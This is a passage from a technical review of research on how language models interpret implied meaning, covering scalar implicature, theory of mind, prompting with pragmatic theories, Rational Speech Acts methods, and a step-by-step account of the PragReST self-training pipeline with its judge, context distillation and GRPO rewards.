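If the pragmatic reading appears early in the trace, one remedy is to take the answer from there. Kou and colleagues tried this on two related models with 8 billion parameters. For questions about what a speaker who said "some" or "or" believed, they used the answer the model gave after 128 tokens of thinking, and they left the answers to all other questions unchanged.

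With the pragmatic reading counted as correct, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the "some" and "or" items rose from 1.2% to 20.5%. The other model, a version of Qwen3-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, went from 2.2% to 8.1%, so most answers from both models were still literal. The researchers report no loss on questions whose correct answer is literal, but their method never changes the answers to those questions. The method also doesn't account for whether the speaker knew enough to justify "not all".

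The researchers also tried to steer the model's thinking from the start by opening the trace with one sentence about what the speaker intends to convey. For comparison, they opened it with an equally long sentence about careful reasoning or about what the words strictly entail. The table shows how often each model took "some" to mean "not all".

| How the model answered | Qwen3-8B (%) | Qwen3-32B (%) | Qwen3.5-9B (%) |
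|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 29.5 | 65.4 | 39.7 |
| Natural thinking | 0.0 | 15.4 | 1.3 |
| Opening about intent | 12.8 | 29.5 | 44.9 |
| Opening about careful reasoning | 2.6 | 10.3 | 11.5 |
| Opening about strict meaning | 9.0 | 9.0 | 5.1 |

In Qwen3.5-9B, the sentence about intent more than made up for the effect of thinking. It helped Qwen3-8B much less, and the sentence about strict meaning helped nearly as much. The intent sentence also lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on indirect answers from 83.5% to 78.2%, although Qwen3-32B's stayed about the same. The results suggest that the opening of a trace can affect how a model reads without any training, but the same sentence doesn't work equally well for every model.

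Kou and colleagues also tried four remedies they had planned in advance. These were adding a sentence at the start of the thinking, adding a check before the thinking ended, fine-tuning a model on its own correct traces, and using such traces for preference tuning. None reached the targets they had set for the development stage. The appendix gives no scores for them, so the remedies may have failed narrowly or had no effect.

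The two failed training attempts are the most relevant to PragReST, which also trains a model on its own reasoning. They suggest that training on traces that happened to reach the right answer may not be enough. PragReST's 8-billion-parameter model did recover some "not all" readings in Kou and colleagues' tests, possibly because its traces compare alternatives, but its training differed in other ways too.

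### Thinking about other people's beliefs

Understanding a speaker often requires theory of mind, the ability to reason about other people's beliefs, wishes and intentions. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether thinking improves this ability by comparing nine models with and without built-in reasoning. Reasoning helped on ToMBench, which covers many kinds of mental state. On ToMATO, which uses conversations, the models without built-in reasoning did better in each comparison.

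Results were mixed on HiToM, a test whose stories involve long chains of belief, such as where one character thinks another thinks an object is. When OpenAI's o3 used more reasoning effort, its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 69.3%. Effort made little difference on the other two tests.

Gong and colleagues argue that long deliberation makes models drift from correct first impressions. But they limited responses to 2,048 tokens wherever a model's settings allowed. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM clustered around 8,000 to 10,000 characters, about the length of 2,048 tokens of English, so some of these responses may have reached the limit before giving an answer.

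This could also partly explain why stopping the thinking early helps. Qwen3-8B scored 48.1% on HiToM when it thought freely and 70.6% when the researchers stopped it after 1,500 tokens and made it answer. But it scored only 55.8% with thinking off, so a moderate amount of thinking did help.

The answer options also caused errors. HiToM's questions can list as many as 15 possible locations, and reasoning models often tried to justify one of them instead of following the story. Removing the options raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 54.9% to 69.1%, but slightly lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B with thinking off. Many tests of implied meaning are also multiple choice, so some apparent failures to understand a speaker may have the same cause.

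de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They gave Claude new versions of familiar belief tests, with small changes designed to catch a model that relies on a memorised pattern. In one, Jake puts toys in a box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without thinking, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes, then corrected itself when asked why. Across 14 questions, Claude scored 10 points with thinking and 7 without.

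De Haan and colleagues take this to mean that thinking helps a model use its existing abilities more reliably. The test was small, and neither version of Claude could handle changes such as putting the object on a chest, where a character would immediately see that someone had moved it. With thinking on, Claude called one such story "a classic false belief task" and gave the standard answer, which was wrong.

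Thinking also made Claude miss a sarcastic remark. In the story, a boy cleaning the kitchen spills flour everywhere, and his father walks in and says "Wow, everything is so clean now!" Claude considered sarcasm but decided that the father had seen only the clean part of the room. With thinking turned off, Claude understood the remark. This is only one story, but it resembles the pattern with "some", in which a model considers the implied meaning and then rejects it.

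These studies mostly vary how much a model thinks without training it for the task. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on theory-of-mind questions. When the data did not allow easy shortcuts, models that learned to think before answering did better than both models that learned to answer directly and models trained with supervised fine-tuning. They also handled altered stories better, and their reasoning traces focused more on the events that determined what a character believed. Thinking may therefore help more when training has taught the model what to think about.

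## What can prompting and outside supervision do?

A developer can also tell a model what to think about without training it, by putting instructions or solved examples in the prompt. Kim, Taylor and Kang (2023), in *Is the Pope Catholic?*, tried this with Grice's theory, giving a model two solved examples before each question from LUDWIG, the test of indirect yes-or-no answers. In one example, Esther asks Juan whether he is going to Paul's party, and he replies "I have to work late." The solution follows Grice's argument for such replies, from the question of what shared knowledge Juan is relying on, to the suggestion that work usually comes before parties, to the conclusion that Juan means "no".

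The model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, scored 63% with no examples, 71% with examples that gave only the answers, and 87% with examples that also gave the reasoning, which was about the human average. With the reasoning included, the model often found the connecting fact in new conversations. When someone asked "Can he walk now?" and heard "He is as strong as an ox", it wrote that such strength implies being able to walk, and answered "yes". But Kim and colleagues did not test examples that reasoned differently, so the improvement may not have come from Grice's theory.

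### Giving the model a theory

In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025) separated the effect of giving a model a pragmatic theory from the effect of a general instruction to reason. They used 520 PragMega questions about polite deceit, indirect requests, irony, metaphor and remarks that break Grice's maxims. Some prompts summarised a theory and told the model to reason in line with it, while others only named the theory. The table shows the percentage of questions that three of the six models answered correctly.

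| Prompt | GPT-4o | phi-4 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 84.2 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| Think step by step | 87.7 | 77.5 | 59.2 |
| Grice's theory, summarised | 94.0 | 87.7 | 65.6 |
| Relevance theory, summarised | 93.5 | 86.7 | 60.4 |
| Grice's theory, name only | 90.2 | 79.6 | 63.5 |
| Invented theory, summarised | 86.9 | 67.8 | 55.4 |
| Invented theory, name only | 90.0 | 80.4 | 58.7 |

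The invented theory, "Distance-Primacy Pragmatic Theory", holds that meaning depends mainly on how far apart two people are standing, so anything said within 50 centimetres is a command. Its name alone helped GPT-4o about as much as the name of Grice's theory did, perhaps because both names suggest that the answer requires interpretation. But the content of a summary matters, since a summary of Grice's theory raised all three models' scores further and a summary of the invented theory lowered them. No control prompt, whether about the invented theory or an unrelated subject such as graph theory, beat either genuine summary on any of the six models.

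GPT-4o improved most on irony. It answered 69% of the irony questions correctly when it had to answer at once, 86% when it reasoned step by step, and 92% with the summary of Grice's theory. But two smaller models did worse with the summary on questions about deceit, such as one in which a boy who has just switched off the television tells his mother that he has been "Reading". Llama 3.1 8B fell from 77% to 66%, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 fell from 82% to 72%. Step-by-step reasoning alone caused more than a third of each drop. The summary may have caused the rest by telling the models to assume that speakers are cooperating, which the boy is not. The larger models did not have this problem.

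Sato and colleagues chose kinds of question that call for more than a literal reading, so their results cannot show whether the prompt also makes a model read hidden meanings into plain remarks, as models sometimes did in the DRInQ tests.

### Exaggerated prices

If a friend says a new kettle cost $10,000, you will probably conclude that it was expensive but cost far less than that. Basic RSA cannot reach this conclusion, because once its literal listener has ruled out a price, later steps cannot restore it. In 2014, Justine Kao and colleagues solved this by allowing for speakers who mainly want to convey how they feel about a price. "$10,000" conveys annoyance well, because anyone who paid that much for a kettle would be upset. A listener who knows what kettles cost can then infer that the speaker was expressing annoyance rather than reporting the price.

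In *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues (2025) turned this reasoning into a prompt. In their solved example, Anne says her toaster cost $1,000. They consider what she might want to communicate, note that toasters rarely cost so much, and conclude that she is probably exaggerating to show that she found it too expensive. The models then estimated how likely various prices were after similar remarks about a kettle, a watch and a laptop. The table shows how closely the models' estimates correlated with people's.

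| Method | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Full RSA-style example | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Example about speakers' goals only | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Example about usual prices only | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| RSA calculation using the model's estimates | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

When asked directly what these things cost, the models gave estimates that correlated with people's at about 0.9. But they used this knowledge poorly when interpreting a remark, and an example that drew attention to usual prices helped more than one that also covered the speaker's goals. This comparison is not entirely fair, because the question in the full example, as printed, is whether Anne thinks the toaster is expensive, while the question in the shorter ones, as in the test, is about price. However, the two shorter examples have the same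 question and answer, and the one about prices still worked better. For these exaggerations, reminding the model of usual prices seems to have been more useful than explaining the speaker's choice of words.

For the last row, Tsvilodub and colleagues asked each model to estimate separately how likely each price was, how likely a buyer would be to find it expensive, and how likely a speaker with a given goal would be to name each figure. An ordinary program then combined the answers. This method worked best for GPT-4o mini and Claude, and for Gemini it did about as well as the best prompt. The program could consider every alternative because the researchers had limited the speaker to a short list of prices.

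Prompting takes little compute and leaves the model's weights unchanged, but someone has to find a prompt that works. The prompt also has to draw on what the model has already learned. It can help a model use what it has learned about the price of kettles, but if the model has not learned that gloves prevent fingerprints, a summary of Grice's theory will not supply that fact.

### Putting RSA around a trained model

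Researchers had combined RSA with neural networks, programs that learn from examples, before today's chatbots existed. McDowell and Goodman (2019), in *Learning from omission*, used a game in which a speaker describes one of three colours and a listener has to pick it out. They built their listener from two networks:

- One takes a description and a colour and gives a number between 0 and 1 for how well the words fit. This replaces the record of which utterances are true in which states.
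- The other, trained on people's descriptions, produces the alternatives. It writes ten descriptions for each colour in view, or thirty per round.

The RSA equations then combine the two to find the colour that the speaker most likely meant.

Earlier researchers trained the word-meaning network as a literal listener and added the RSA steps only at test time. McDowell and Goodman also ran those steps during training, adjusting the learned meanings so that the pragmatic listener would choose the right colour more often. This lets the network learn from what a speaker leaves out. If someone says "dark blue", a literal learner finds out only that these words fit the target better than the other colours. A pragmatic learner can also infer that "blue" must fit one of the other colours too, because otherwise the speaker would have just said "blue".

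The listener chose the right colour 86.6% of the time without pragmatic reasoning, 86.7% with it used only at test time, and 87.7% with it used in training as well. In a harder version of the game, which used three-by-three grids of colours that take longer to describe, the listener's accuracy was 54.4%, 54.6% and 62.0%, while people scored 93%. On the colour task, pragmatic training helped more when the network had fewer training examples.

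This experiment directly tests whether counterfactual reasoning adds anything to ordinary training. Both versions of the listener learned from the same rounds of the game and used the same kind of network for word meanings, so the gain came from considering what else the speaker could have said. Some of it may have come from a general smoothing effect, since the literal learner tended to memorise quirks of small data sets more than the pragmatic one did. The game is also much simpler than conversation, because all three possible meanings are in view and the training data include the right answer.

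### Choosing a clue

*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) applies RSA to modern language models through a party game that covers a much wider range of topics. A speaker sees a target number and a scale between two opposites, such as "hot" at 0 and "cold" at 100. If the target is 75, the speaker might say "early winter", and the listener guesses the number from that clue. The researchers wrote 100 such problems and recruited 708 people to write clues and guess the numbers.

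As listeners, the best models were already about as accurate as people, and RSA did not improve them significantly. To apply RSA, the researchers had the model write one alternative clue for each possible number, then calculated which number a speaker would most likely have meant. Supplying better or worse alternatives made little difference. The researchers suspect the models were too sure of their first guesses for the calculation to change much. When models reasoned in writing, they also often compared alternative clues without being told to.

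RSA helped much more when the model was the speaker. The model proposed 32 clues and simulated a listener's guesses, and RSA favoured clues likely to lead that listener to the right number. On a scale from "short" to "long" with a target of 60, Qwen3 32B first suggested "jeans", and human listeners guessed 84 on average. With RSA it chose "novella", and they guessed 49. When a person gave the clue "Hollywood movie", the average guess was 59.

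Across all the problems, human listeners' guesses were off by an average of 15.5 points with the model's ordinary clues and 11.9 with RSA. When the model reasoned step by step before proposing clues, RSA cut the error from 14.2 to 11.6. Clues written by people gave an error of 9.0. RSA appeared to help more when Qwen3 32B judged the clues, reducing the error from 14.4 to 7.7, below the 9.9 for human clues. A model that uses itself as the listener when choosing clues may favour ones that work for it but not for people. RSA also had 32 clues to choose from, so the comparison does not show how much better it is than other ways of choosing among several candidates.

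### Allowing for irony

*(RSA)^2* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues, 2025) handles literally false remarks more generally than Kao's model does. Its listener considers the rhetorical strategies the speaker might be using, such as irony or exaggeration, and interprets the remark under each, without needing to work out what feeling the speaker wants to express. If someone says "The weather is amazing" during a blizzard, the literal strategy leads to "amazing" and irony leads to "terrible". The listener then weighs these interpretations by how likely each strategy is.

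They tested this on 50 short scenes, half ironic and half sincere. In one ironic scene, a teacher says of a pupil who did badly in an entrance exam, "This one is really sharp." Mistral-7B-Instruct estimated the probability of each strategy and each meaning, and Llama 3.1 8B wrote 50 alternative remarks for each scene. On average, Mistral alone gave the correct meaning a probability of 0.73, and the best version of the new method raised this to 0.85.

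The improvement was limited to the ironic scenes, where the probability of the correct meaning rose from 0.48 to more than 0.8. In the sincere scenes, it fell from 0.95 to 0.77. The model recognised most of the irony, but it also treated sincere remarks as possibly ironic, giving the literal strategy an average probability of only 0.55. A test with only ironic remarks, like Sato and colleagues' irony questions, would not have detected this decline.

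Comparing the remark with alternatives also contributed little. The best score came from the step before, in which the model decided on a strategy and interpreted the remark accordingly. Adding the comparison left the score almost unchanged, at 0.84. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues attribute this to the alternatives, many of which stated the same meaning plainly. For the pupil who failed, Llama wrote remarks such as "Her scores were well below average." A speaker with many ways to say that the pupil did badly is unlikely to choose any particular one, so the listener learns little from the teacher's choice of "sharp."

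Sampling from a model therefore keeps the set of alternatives small enough to calculate with, but the set may lack useful contrasts. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues suggest generating alternatives separately for each possible meaning. McDowell and Goodman had done something similar when they sampled descriptions of every colour in view, which was easy because there were only three.

### Learning from labels and a stronger model

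Training can improve a model's interpretation so that users no longer need a special prompt or a separate calculation. It needs examples of good interpretation, which usually come from people or another model. In *Rethinking Pragmatics in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) used preference tuning on social inferences and judged models on open-ended answers. Preference tuning seems well suited to this because several replies to a hint may be acceptable even when one is clearly better than another. In *Understand the Implication*, Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025) reported that preference tuning worked better than supervised fine-tuning when the data contained answers without reasoning. Preference tuning also did better in Yu and colleagues' comparison of training stages.

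Sravanthi and colleagues added explanations to existing collections of indirect answers that people had labelled "yes" or "no". They first had GPT-4o mini write more indirect answers, then gave it each question, reply and correct label and asked it to explain how the reply led to that label. Preference tuning also needs bad explanations to contrast with the good ones. GPT-4o mini usually justified the correct answer even when told to justify the wrong one, so a linguist wrote 50 templates for typical misunderstandings, such as treating the reply as irrelevant to the question.

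They trained three small models to give either the label alone or an explanation followed by the label. In one example, someone asks whether a part of New York is crowded and busy, and is told "It never sleeps." A model trained on explanations wrote that the area is always active and therefore probably crowded, and answered "yes", while a model trained only on labels answered "no". The table shows the average F1 score, which reflects both missed answers and false alarms, on three sets of indirect answers.

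| Training | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5 | 70.9 | 69.6 |
| Supervised, labels only | 44.8 | 71.4 | 82.2 |
| Supervised, with explanations | 82.3 | 78.4 | 93.3 |
| Preference tuning, labels only | 67.9 | 80.8 | 88.5 |
| Preference tuning, with explanations | 81.9 | 82.1 | 84.2 |

Sravanthi and colleagues report that training with explanations improved accuracy by 11.12% over training on labels. This is close to the average of the six differences in the table, which range from a loss of 4.3 points to a gain of 37.5. The largest gain is partly due to a weak baseline, because training on labels made Llama 3.2 1B less accurate than it was with no training. Without that case, the average gain is 5.8 points.

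The models trained on explanations differed from those trained on labels in more than the content of their training data. An explanation contains far more words than a "yes" or "no", so they had much more text to learn from in a single pass through the data. They also wrote out their reasoning before answering in the test, while the label-trained models answered at once. Either difference could account for some of the gain. Scores fell sharply when the researchers replaced the good explanations with bad ones, in the worst case to 2%, but this doesn't show how much good explanations add beyond the extra text and the chance to reason.

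The models' explanations connect the reply to the answer, but they need not include anything else the speaker could have said. The explanation in the New York example includes no alternative to "It never sleeps." So if training on explanations helps, the improvement need not come from comparing alternatives.

### Does the training carry over?

Sravanthi and colleagues also tested Gemma 2 on other tasks, and report that training on explanations gave an average improvement of 16.10% over training on labels. The gains were much larger on some tests than on others. On three tests that mostly concern figurative language, explanations added 4.9 points with supervised fine-tuning and 1.1 with preference tuning. They added 35.7 and 22.8 points on a second group of tests, which covered indirect answers from LUDWIG, presupposition, and deixis (the use of words such as "this" or "here" whose reference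 depends on the situation).

The supervised model's score on deixis rose from 4.3 to 69.3, far above the untrained model's 15.8, so explanations clearly helped there. The evidence for presupposition is weaker. The F1 score rose from 19.0 to 44.3, but recall, the share of each kind of answer that the model got right, averaged only 57.6%, up from 50.9%. A model that always gave the same answer to a two-way question would average 50%. Much of the apparent gain may therefore have come from the model balancing its answers better rather than from recognising what speakers took for granted. LUDWIG was not entirely new to the model either, because part of the training data was new replies to LUDWIG's questions.

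The best of these small models, Gemma 2 trained with supervised fine-tuning on explanations, scored 93.3 on the three sets of indirect answers, about the same as Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 70B with no extra training (93.1). The method is therefore useful for building a small, cheap model that interprets indirect answers well. But it relied on human labels for the original data, a linguist for the bad explanations, and GPT-4o mini for the good ones. A developer whose model is already as good as any available teacher would need another source of explanations.

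## How does counterfactual self-training work?

PragReST trains a model on explanations that the model itself writes. Park and colleagues start with a model that can already follow instructions and reason before answering. It writes practice questions with answers, and the self-judge, an untuned copy of the same model, scores their quality. The model then works through the higher-scoring half, following a script for comparing what a speaker said with what they might have said instead. Next, it trains on the resulting reasoning without the script. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards it for correct answers. The counts given for each step are from the run on Qwen3-14B, which has 14 billion parameters.

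Park and colleagues wrote the script and the quality criteria, chose which kinds of inference to cover, and checked a few example questions by hand. But nobody labels the training questions, and no stronger model supplies answers.

### Writing the practice questions

The model first lists 1,000 short topics, such as "Healthy Meal Prep" and "Modern Travel Planner". Park and colleagues pair each topic with six kinds of pragmatic inference, taken from a 2025 survey by Bolei Ma and others:

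- Context and deixis: what words such as "this" or "there" refer to.
- Implicature and presupposition: what a speaker implies or takes for granted.
- Speech acts and intent: what a speaker is doing with an utterance, such as making a request.
- Discourse and coherence: how remarks in a conversation connect.
- Social pragmatics: how roles, power, culture and social norms affect meaning.
- Metaphor: what a figurative description means in the situation.

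This gives 6,000 prompts. Each contains a description of one kind of inference, some examples, and an instruction to write a scene, a question about it and a short answer. Answering the question must require pragmatic interpretation. A program rejects duplicates and items with missing parts, but in this run all 6,000 items were usable.

A question from PragMega, a test that was not part of the training data, can illustrate the later steps. Paul is running late for an interview. As he cleans his shoes, he tells his wife, Jane, that he would like to wear his blue shirt but it has a lot of creases. The question asks what he might be trying to convey, and the answer is that he wants Jane to iron the shirt. Suppose the model had written this item itself, given the topic of job interviews and the category of speech acts. The scores and responses in the rest of the example are invented.

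### One score with two uses

The self-judge receives each item, along with accepted and rejected examples of the same kind, and outputs "yes" or "no" to indicate whether the item is high-quality. A high-quality item must have a clear question, an answer that depends on pragmatic interpretation, and a scene that supports that answer better than any other.

Park and colleagues do not simply count the "yes" verdicts. They look at the probabilities that the judge assigns to the two words as the first token of its reply, and calculate a margin:

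m = p(yes) − p(no)

The margin runs from −1 to 1. If the judge assigns "yes" a probability of 0.93 and "no" 0.05 for the shirt item, the margin is 0.88. Another item might get 0.60 and 0.38, for a margin of 0.22. The judge would probably output "yes" for both, but the margin shows that "yes" has a much larger lead on the first item.

Park and colleagues first use the margin to rank the items. They keep the top half while balancing the six kinds of inference, which leaves 500 of each kind, or 3,000 in total. Because this standard is relative, 500 metaphor items would get through even if most of the metaphor items were poor.

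The second use is to grade answers. The judge receives the scene, the question, the reference answer that the model wrote with the item, and a new candidate answer, and assesses whether the candidate is correct in meaning. Park and colleagues accept the candidate if the margin is above 0.8, which requires a "yes" probability of more than 0.9 when "yes" and "no" share nearly all the probability. They chose this cut-off after comparing the judge's decisions with human labels, which the decisions matched often but not always.

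### Reasoning with the script

The model now answers the 3,000 questions using a prompt that contains the counterfactual script and a description of the relevant kind of inference. The script instructs the model to treat the speaker as roughly rational and informative, identify the literal meaning, consider the context and what the speaker probably knows, and ask why the speaker chose these words over others.

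Under the script, the model must also name one alternative that would have been more direct, stronger or more literal. It should explain what that alternative would have implied and why the actual words suggest something else. Its reasoning should follow a pattern that Park and colleagues draw from RSA and IBR, which begins "If the speaker had intended X, they would likely have said Y." Finally, the model should not infer more than the context, shared background and choice of words support.

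In the shirt example, the model might write that if Paul had only wanted to complain, he would probably have said "That shirt is a mess." But he was late and busy with his shoes, and he told Jane that he wanted to wear the shirt, so he was more likely asking her to iron it.

The judge accepted 2,816 answers, about 94% of the number of questions. This suggests that the model could usually recover its own intended answers when it had the script. But the judge checks only the final answer, so a trace with an implausible alternative, or none at all, passes if its conclusion matches the reference. The training data therefore contain counterfactual reasoning only to the extent that the model followed the script.

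Park and colleagues also trained a matched control, a model that goes through the same pipeline with only the ingredient under test replaced. Its prompt contains a much shorter instruction to consider the pragmatic meaning in context and output only the final answer. This instruction leaves out the comparison with alternatives, but it also leaves out the script's other advice, such as considering what the speaker knows.

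### Taking the script away

Before supervised fine-tuning, Park and colleagues remove the script and the description of the kind of inference from the input. They leave the response unchanged:

- When writing the response, the model sees the script, the description and the problem.
- When training on the response, it sees only the problem, and learns to produce the same reasoning trace and answer.

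They use 2,759 of the accepted responses for training and set aside 57 to check progress.

Fine-tuning makes each token of the target response more probable given the input. If the script stayed in the input, its instructions would already make the model fairly likely to write a comparison. Training would have less to change, and might only make the model better at following the script. When the input contains only the story about Paul, the model is less likely to begin its trace by considering what he would have said otherwise, so training has to change the weights until the story alone makes such a trace likely.

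This technique is called context distillation. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, compare it to learning a friend's phone number, which you recall digit by digit at first but can type without thinking after enough repetition. In their method, the teacher and student start as the same model and differ only in what they see and what they have to produce, whereas in ordinary distillation the student learns from a model with different weights.

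In one experiment by Snell and colleagues, the teacher saw instructions and examples for a range of language tasks, while the student saw only the inputs. The student's answers scored 9.0 for overlap with the reference answers before training and 34.7 afterwards, compared with 43.4 for the teacher. Much of this gain came from learning what the task was, which the untrained student had no way to know. PragReST's questions already make the task clear, so its model has to learn a way of reasoning. It also still writes out its reasoning, whereas some of Snell and colleagues' students learned to give the final answer directly.

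A model trained this way can learn to respond to the wrong cue. Snell and colleagues trained a student model to perform whichever task a number in the prompt stood for. When each number always appeared with the same kind of text, the student often ignored the number and responded to the text. If the text then came with a different number, the student still performed the text's usual task with 61% accuracy. Training each number with a mix of texts reduced this to 16%.

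PragReST has no comparable mixture, because every item is supposed to require pragmatic interpretation. The model therefore gets little practice at recognising when a remark is meant literally, and it could learn to look for a hidden meaning whenever it sees a short scene followed by a question. The script's warning against inferring too much may help prevent this, but only to the extent that the traces reflect it.

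The Hugging Face page for the released 8-billion-parameter model, *Qwen3-8B-PragReST*, gives a sample prompt. In it, Ken asks Mary whether she wants tea with milk or sugar, and she replies "In a cup." The prompt asks the model to say what Mary is likely implying and to explain the pragmatic reasoning. It doesn't mention alternatives.

Context distillation has another weakness, which Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) call exposure bias in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*. During fine-tuning, the student learns to continue text that the teacher wrote, but when it answers by itself, it has to continue its own text, including any early mistakes. Ye and colleagues therefore had the student write responses without the extra context, then adjusted its word choices towards those of a teacher that could see the context.

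They tested this with prompts designed for medical questions. Llama 3.2 3B answered 59.4% of the questions correctly without the prompt and 66.4% with it. Ordinary context distillation raised the score without the prompt to 71.0%, and learning from its own responses raised it to 76.3%. Learning from its own responses was not always better, but the result shows that a trained model can do better without the prompt than the original model does with it. PragReST's fine-tuning resembles ordinary context distillation, and in its next stage the model learns from its own responses.

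### Rewarding correct answers

GRPO starts from the fine-tuned model and reuses the 3,000 questions. Park and colleagues first have the model answer each question eight times, and drop the questions for which the judge accepts all eight answers. They list 3,000 prompts for this stage, which seems to be the number before any were dropped.

They took the idea from *DAPO* (2025), a modified version of GRPO developed for mathematics. If every response gets the same reward, none is better than the group average and the model learns nothing from the comparison. For the same reason, DAPO also excludes questions on which every response is wrong. Park and colleagues keep those questions because the model may start getting some of them right later in training. The risk is that some are impossible because the reference answer is wrong. The 3,000 questions also include those for which the model had no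 accepted answer even with the script.

During training, the model writes eight new responses to each remaining question. Each response gets a reward with two parts:

R = 1 × format score + 2 × correctness score

The format score is 0, 0.5 or 1, with half a point for one properly marked thinking section and half a point for a final answer in a marked box after it. The correctness score is 1 if the judge's margin for the answer is above 0.8, and 0 otherwise. A correct answer therefore scores higher than a wrong one even if its formatting is imperfect.

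Suppose that all eight responses about Paul have the right format. Three conclude that he wants Jane to iron the shirt, and five that he is just unhappy about the creases. The three correct responses get a reward of 3 and the five wrong ones get 1. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages, which express how far each response is above or below the group average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

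1. The mean reward is (3 × 3 + 5 × 1) / 8 = 1.75.
2. The correct responses are 1.25 above the mean and the wrong ones 0.75 below it.
3. The average squared difference from the mean is (3 × 1.25² + 5 × 0.75²) / 8 = 0.9375, so the standard deviation is about 0.97.
4. Each correct response has an advantage of 1.25 / 0.97, or about +1.29, and each wrong one has −0.75 / 0.97, or about −0.77.

*OR Else* (2026) points out that the result depends on which definition of standard deviation the program uses. Dividing by seven instead of eight in the third step gives +1.21 and −0.72.

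Training then makes the tokens in the correct responses more probable and those in the wrong responses less probable, in proportion to these advantages. This applies to the whole response, including its reasoning. If the three correct responses compared Paul's words with a plain complaint and the other five did not, the model would become more likely to make that comparison. If all eight made it, training would reinforce whatever else distinguished the correct responses.

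The size of the advantages depends on how often the model is right:

| Correct responses out of eight | Advantage of each correct response | Advantage of each wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 5 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

An answer that the judge marks correct therefore has a large effect if the model usually gets the question wrong. This helps when the model has found the right interpretation for the first time, but does harm when the judge has accepted a bad answer by mistake.

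Dividing by the standard deviation also weakens the intended priority of correctness over format. When all eight responses have the same format, the weight of 2 makes no difference, because it scales the standard deviation by as much as the gap between correct and wrong rewards. If every answer is wrong, seven perfectly formatted responses might get a reward of 1 and one with a formatting fault might get 0.5. The faulty response then has an advantage of −2.65, the same as a single wrong answer among seven correct ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the general problem that a smaller standard deviation produces larger advantages.

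Two limits keep the model from changing too quickly or too much. The first, called clipping, restricts how much a token's probability can change in an update. *DAPO* gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.01, which can rise only to 0.012 under the usual limit of 20%. A rare but correct interpretation may therefore need several updates to become common.

The second limit is a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. The penalty measures how much the next-token probabilities of the model being trained differ from those of the fine-tuned model, weighted by 0.02. Park and colleagues include it to preserve the counterfactual reasoning that the model learned from the traces. The reward does not directly protect this reasoning because it depends only on the format and the final answer, so a model that found an easier way to reach the same answers could abandon the comparison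 without losing reward. DAPO leaves out the penalty on the grounds that a model learning long mathematical reasoning needs to move far from its starting point.

The length limit may also affect what the model learns. Responses are limited to 1,536 tokens, and one that is still reasoning at that point has no boxed answer, so it gets no reward for correctness. This encourages the model to finish sooner. Kou and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B chose "not all" more often after brief thinking than after long thinking, so some of PragReST's improvement over the original model could come from shorter traces. The matched control trains under the same limit, so it is a better comparison on this point than the original model.

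### Choosing which version to keep

Park and colleagues go through the questions four times, updating the model after each batch of 128. With 3,000 questions or fewer, that is at most about 90 updates. The run takes about two and a half hours on five Nvidia H200 processors, one of which is reserved for the judge.

They save a checkpoint after every update, and the last is not necessarily the best. To compare them, they generate new questions the same way as before and sample 100 of each kind, removing any that also appear in the training data. Every checkpoint answers each question once, always choosing the most probable next token so that chance does not affect the scores. The judge grades the answers with the same 0.8 cut-off, and they choose the checkpoint with the most correct answers, or the later one if two are tied.

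This procedure selects a checkpoint without using the test questions, so Park and colleagues could not pick the one that happened to do best on them. But the same judge provides both the training reward and the selection score. If the model learned to write answers that the judge wrongly accepts, the selection would also favour checkpoints that write such answers.

### How it differs from Rational Speech Acts

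The script shares RSA's central idea of comparing what a speaker said with what they could have said. For the shirt, an RSA model would list what Paul might want and what he might say, then calculate how likely each purpose was given his choice of words. PragReST doesn't calculate these probabilities or use a separate model of the speaker, and its trace usually needs only one alternative. The probabilities in the self-judge's margin concern whether an item or answer is acceptable, not what Paul would say.

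With only one alternative, the script's pattern can support the wrong conclusion. If Paul had wanted Jane to iron the shirt, he could have said "Please iron my shirt," but he didn't, so perhaps he was only complaining. The script encourages this argument because it requires a more direct alternative, and a direct request is the obvious one. An RSA model could avoid the mistake by giving the direct request a cost, such as sounding demanding, or by treating a request as more likely from the start. In PragReST, the model has to account for politeness and the situation without such numbers. If it draws the wrong conclusion, the judge should reject the answer because it doesn't match the reference. The reference answer therefore partly replaces RSA's costs and priors, but only during training.

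Leaving out the equations also lets Park and colleagues use the script for metaphors as well as indirect requests. Standard RSA cannot explain how someone who says "This town is a chimney" means that the town is dirty, just as it cannot explain the $10,000 kettle, and Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues prove that this limit is general.

Other researchers have used neural networks to supply the alternatives but kept an explicit calculation to compare them. *Generating Pragmatic Examples* (2023) trains a system to infer the program a user wants from a few examples. It uses a speaker model to choose examples and a listener model to guess the intended program. Pragmatic inference then selects the most informative examples for training, so that the trained system does not have to search through every possible program and example. Like PragReST, this method moves the comparison of alternatives into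 training, but its training data come from a calculation over speaker and listener models, whereas PragReST's come from a model's written account of such a comparison.

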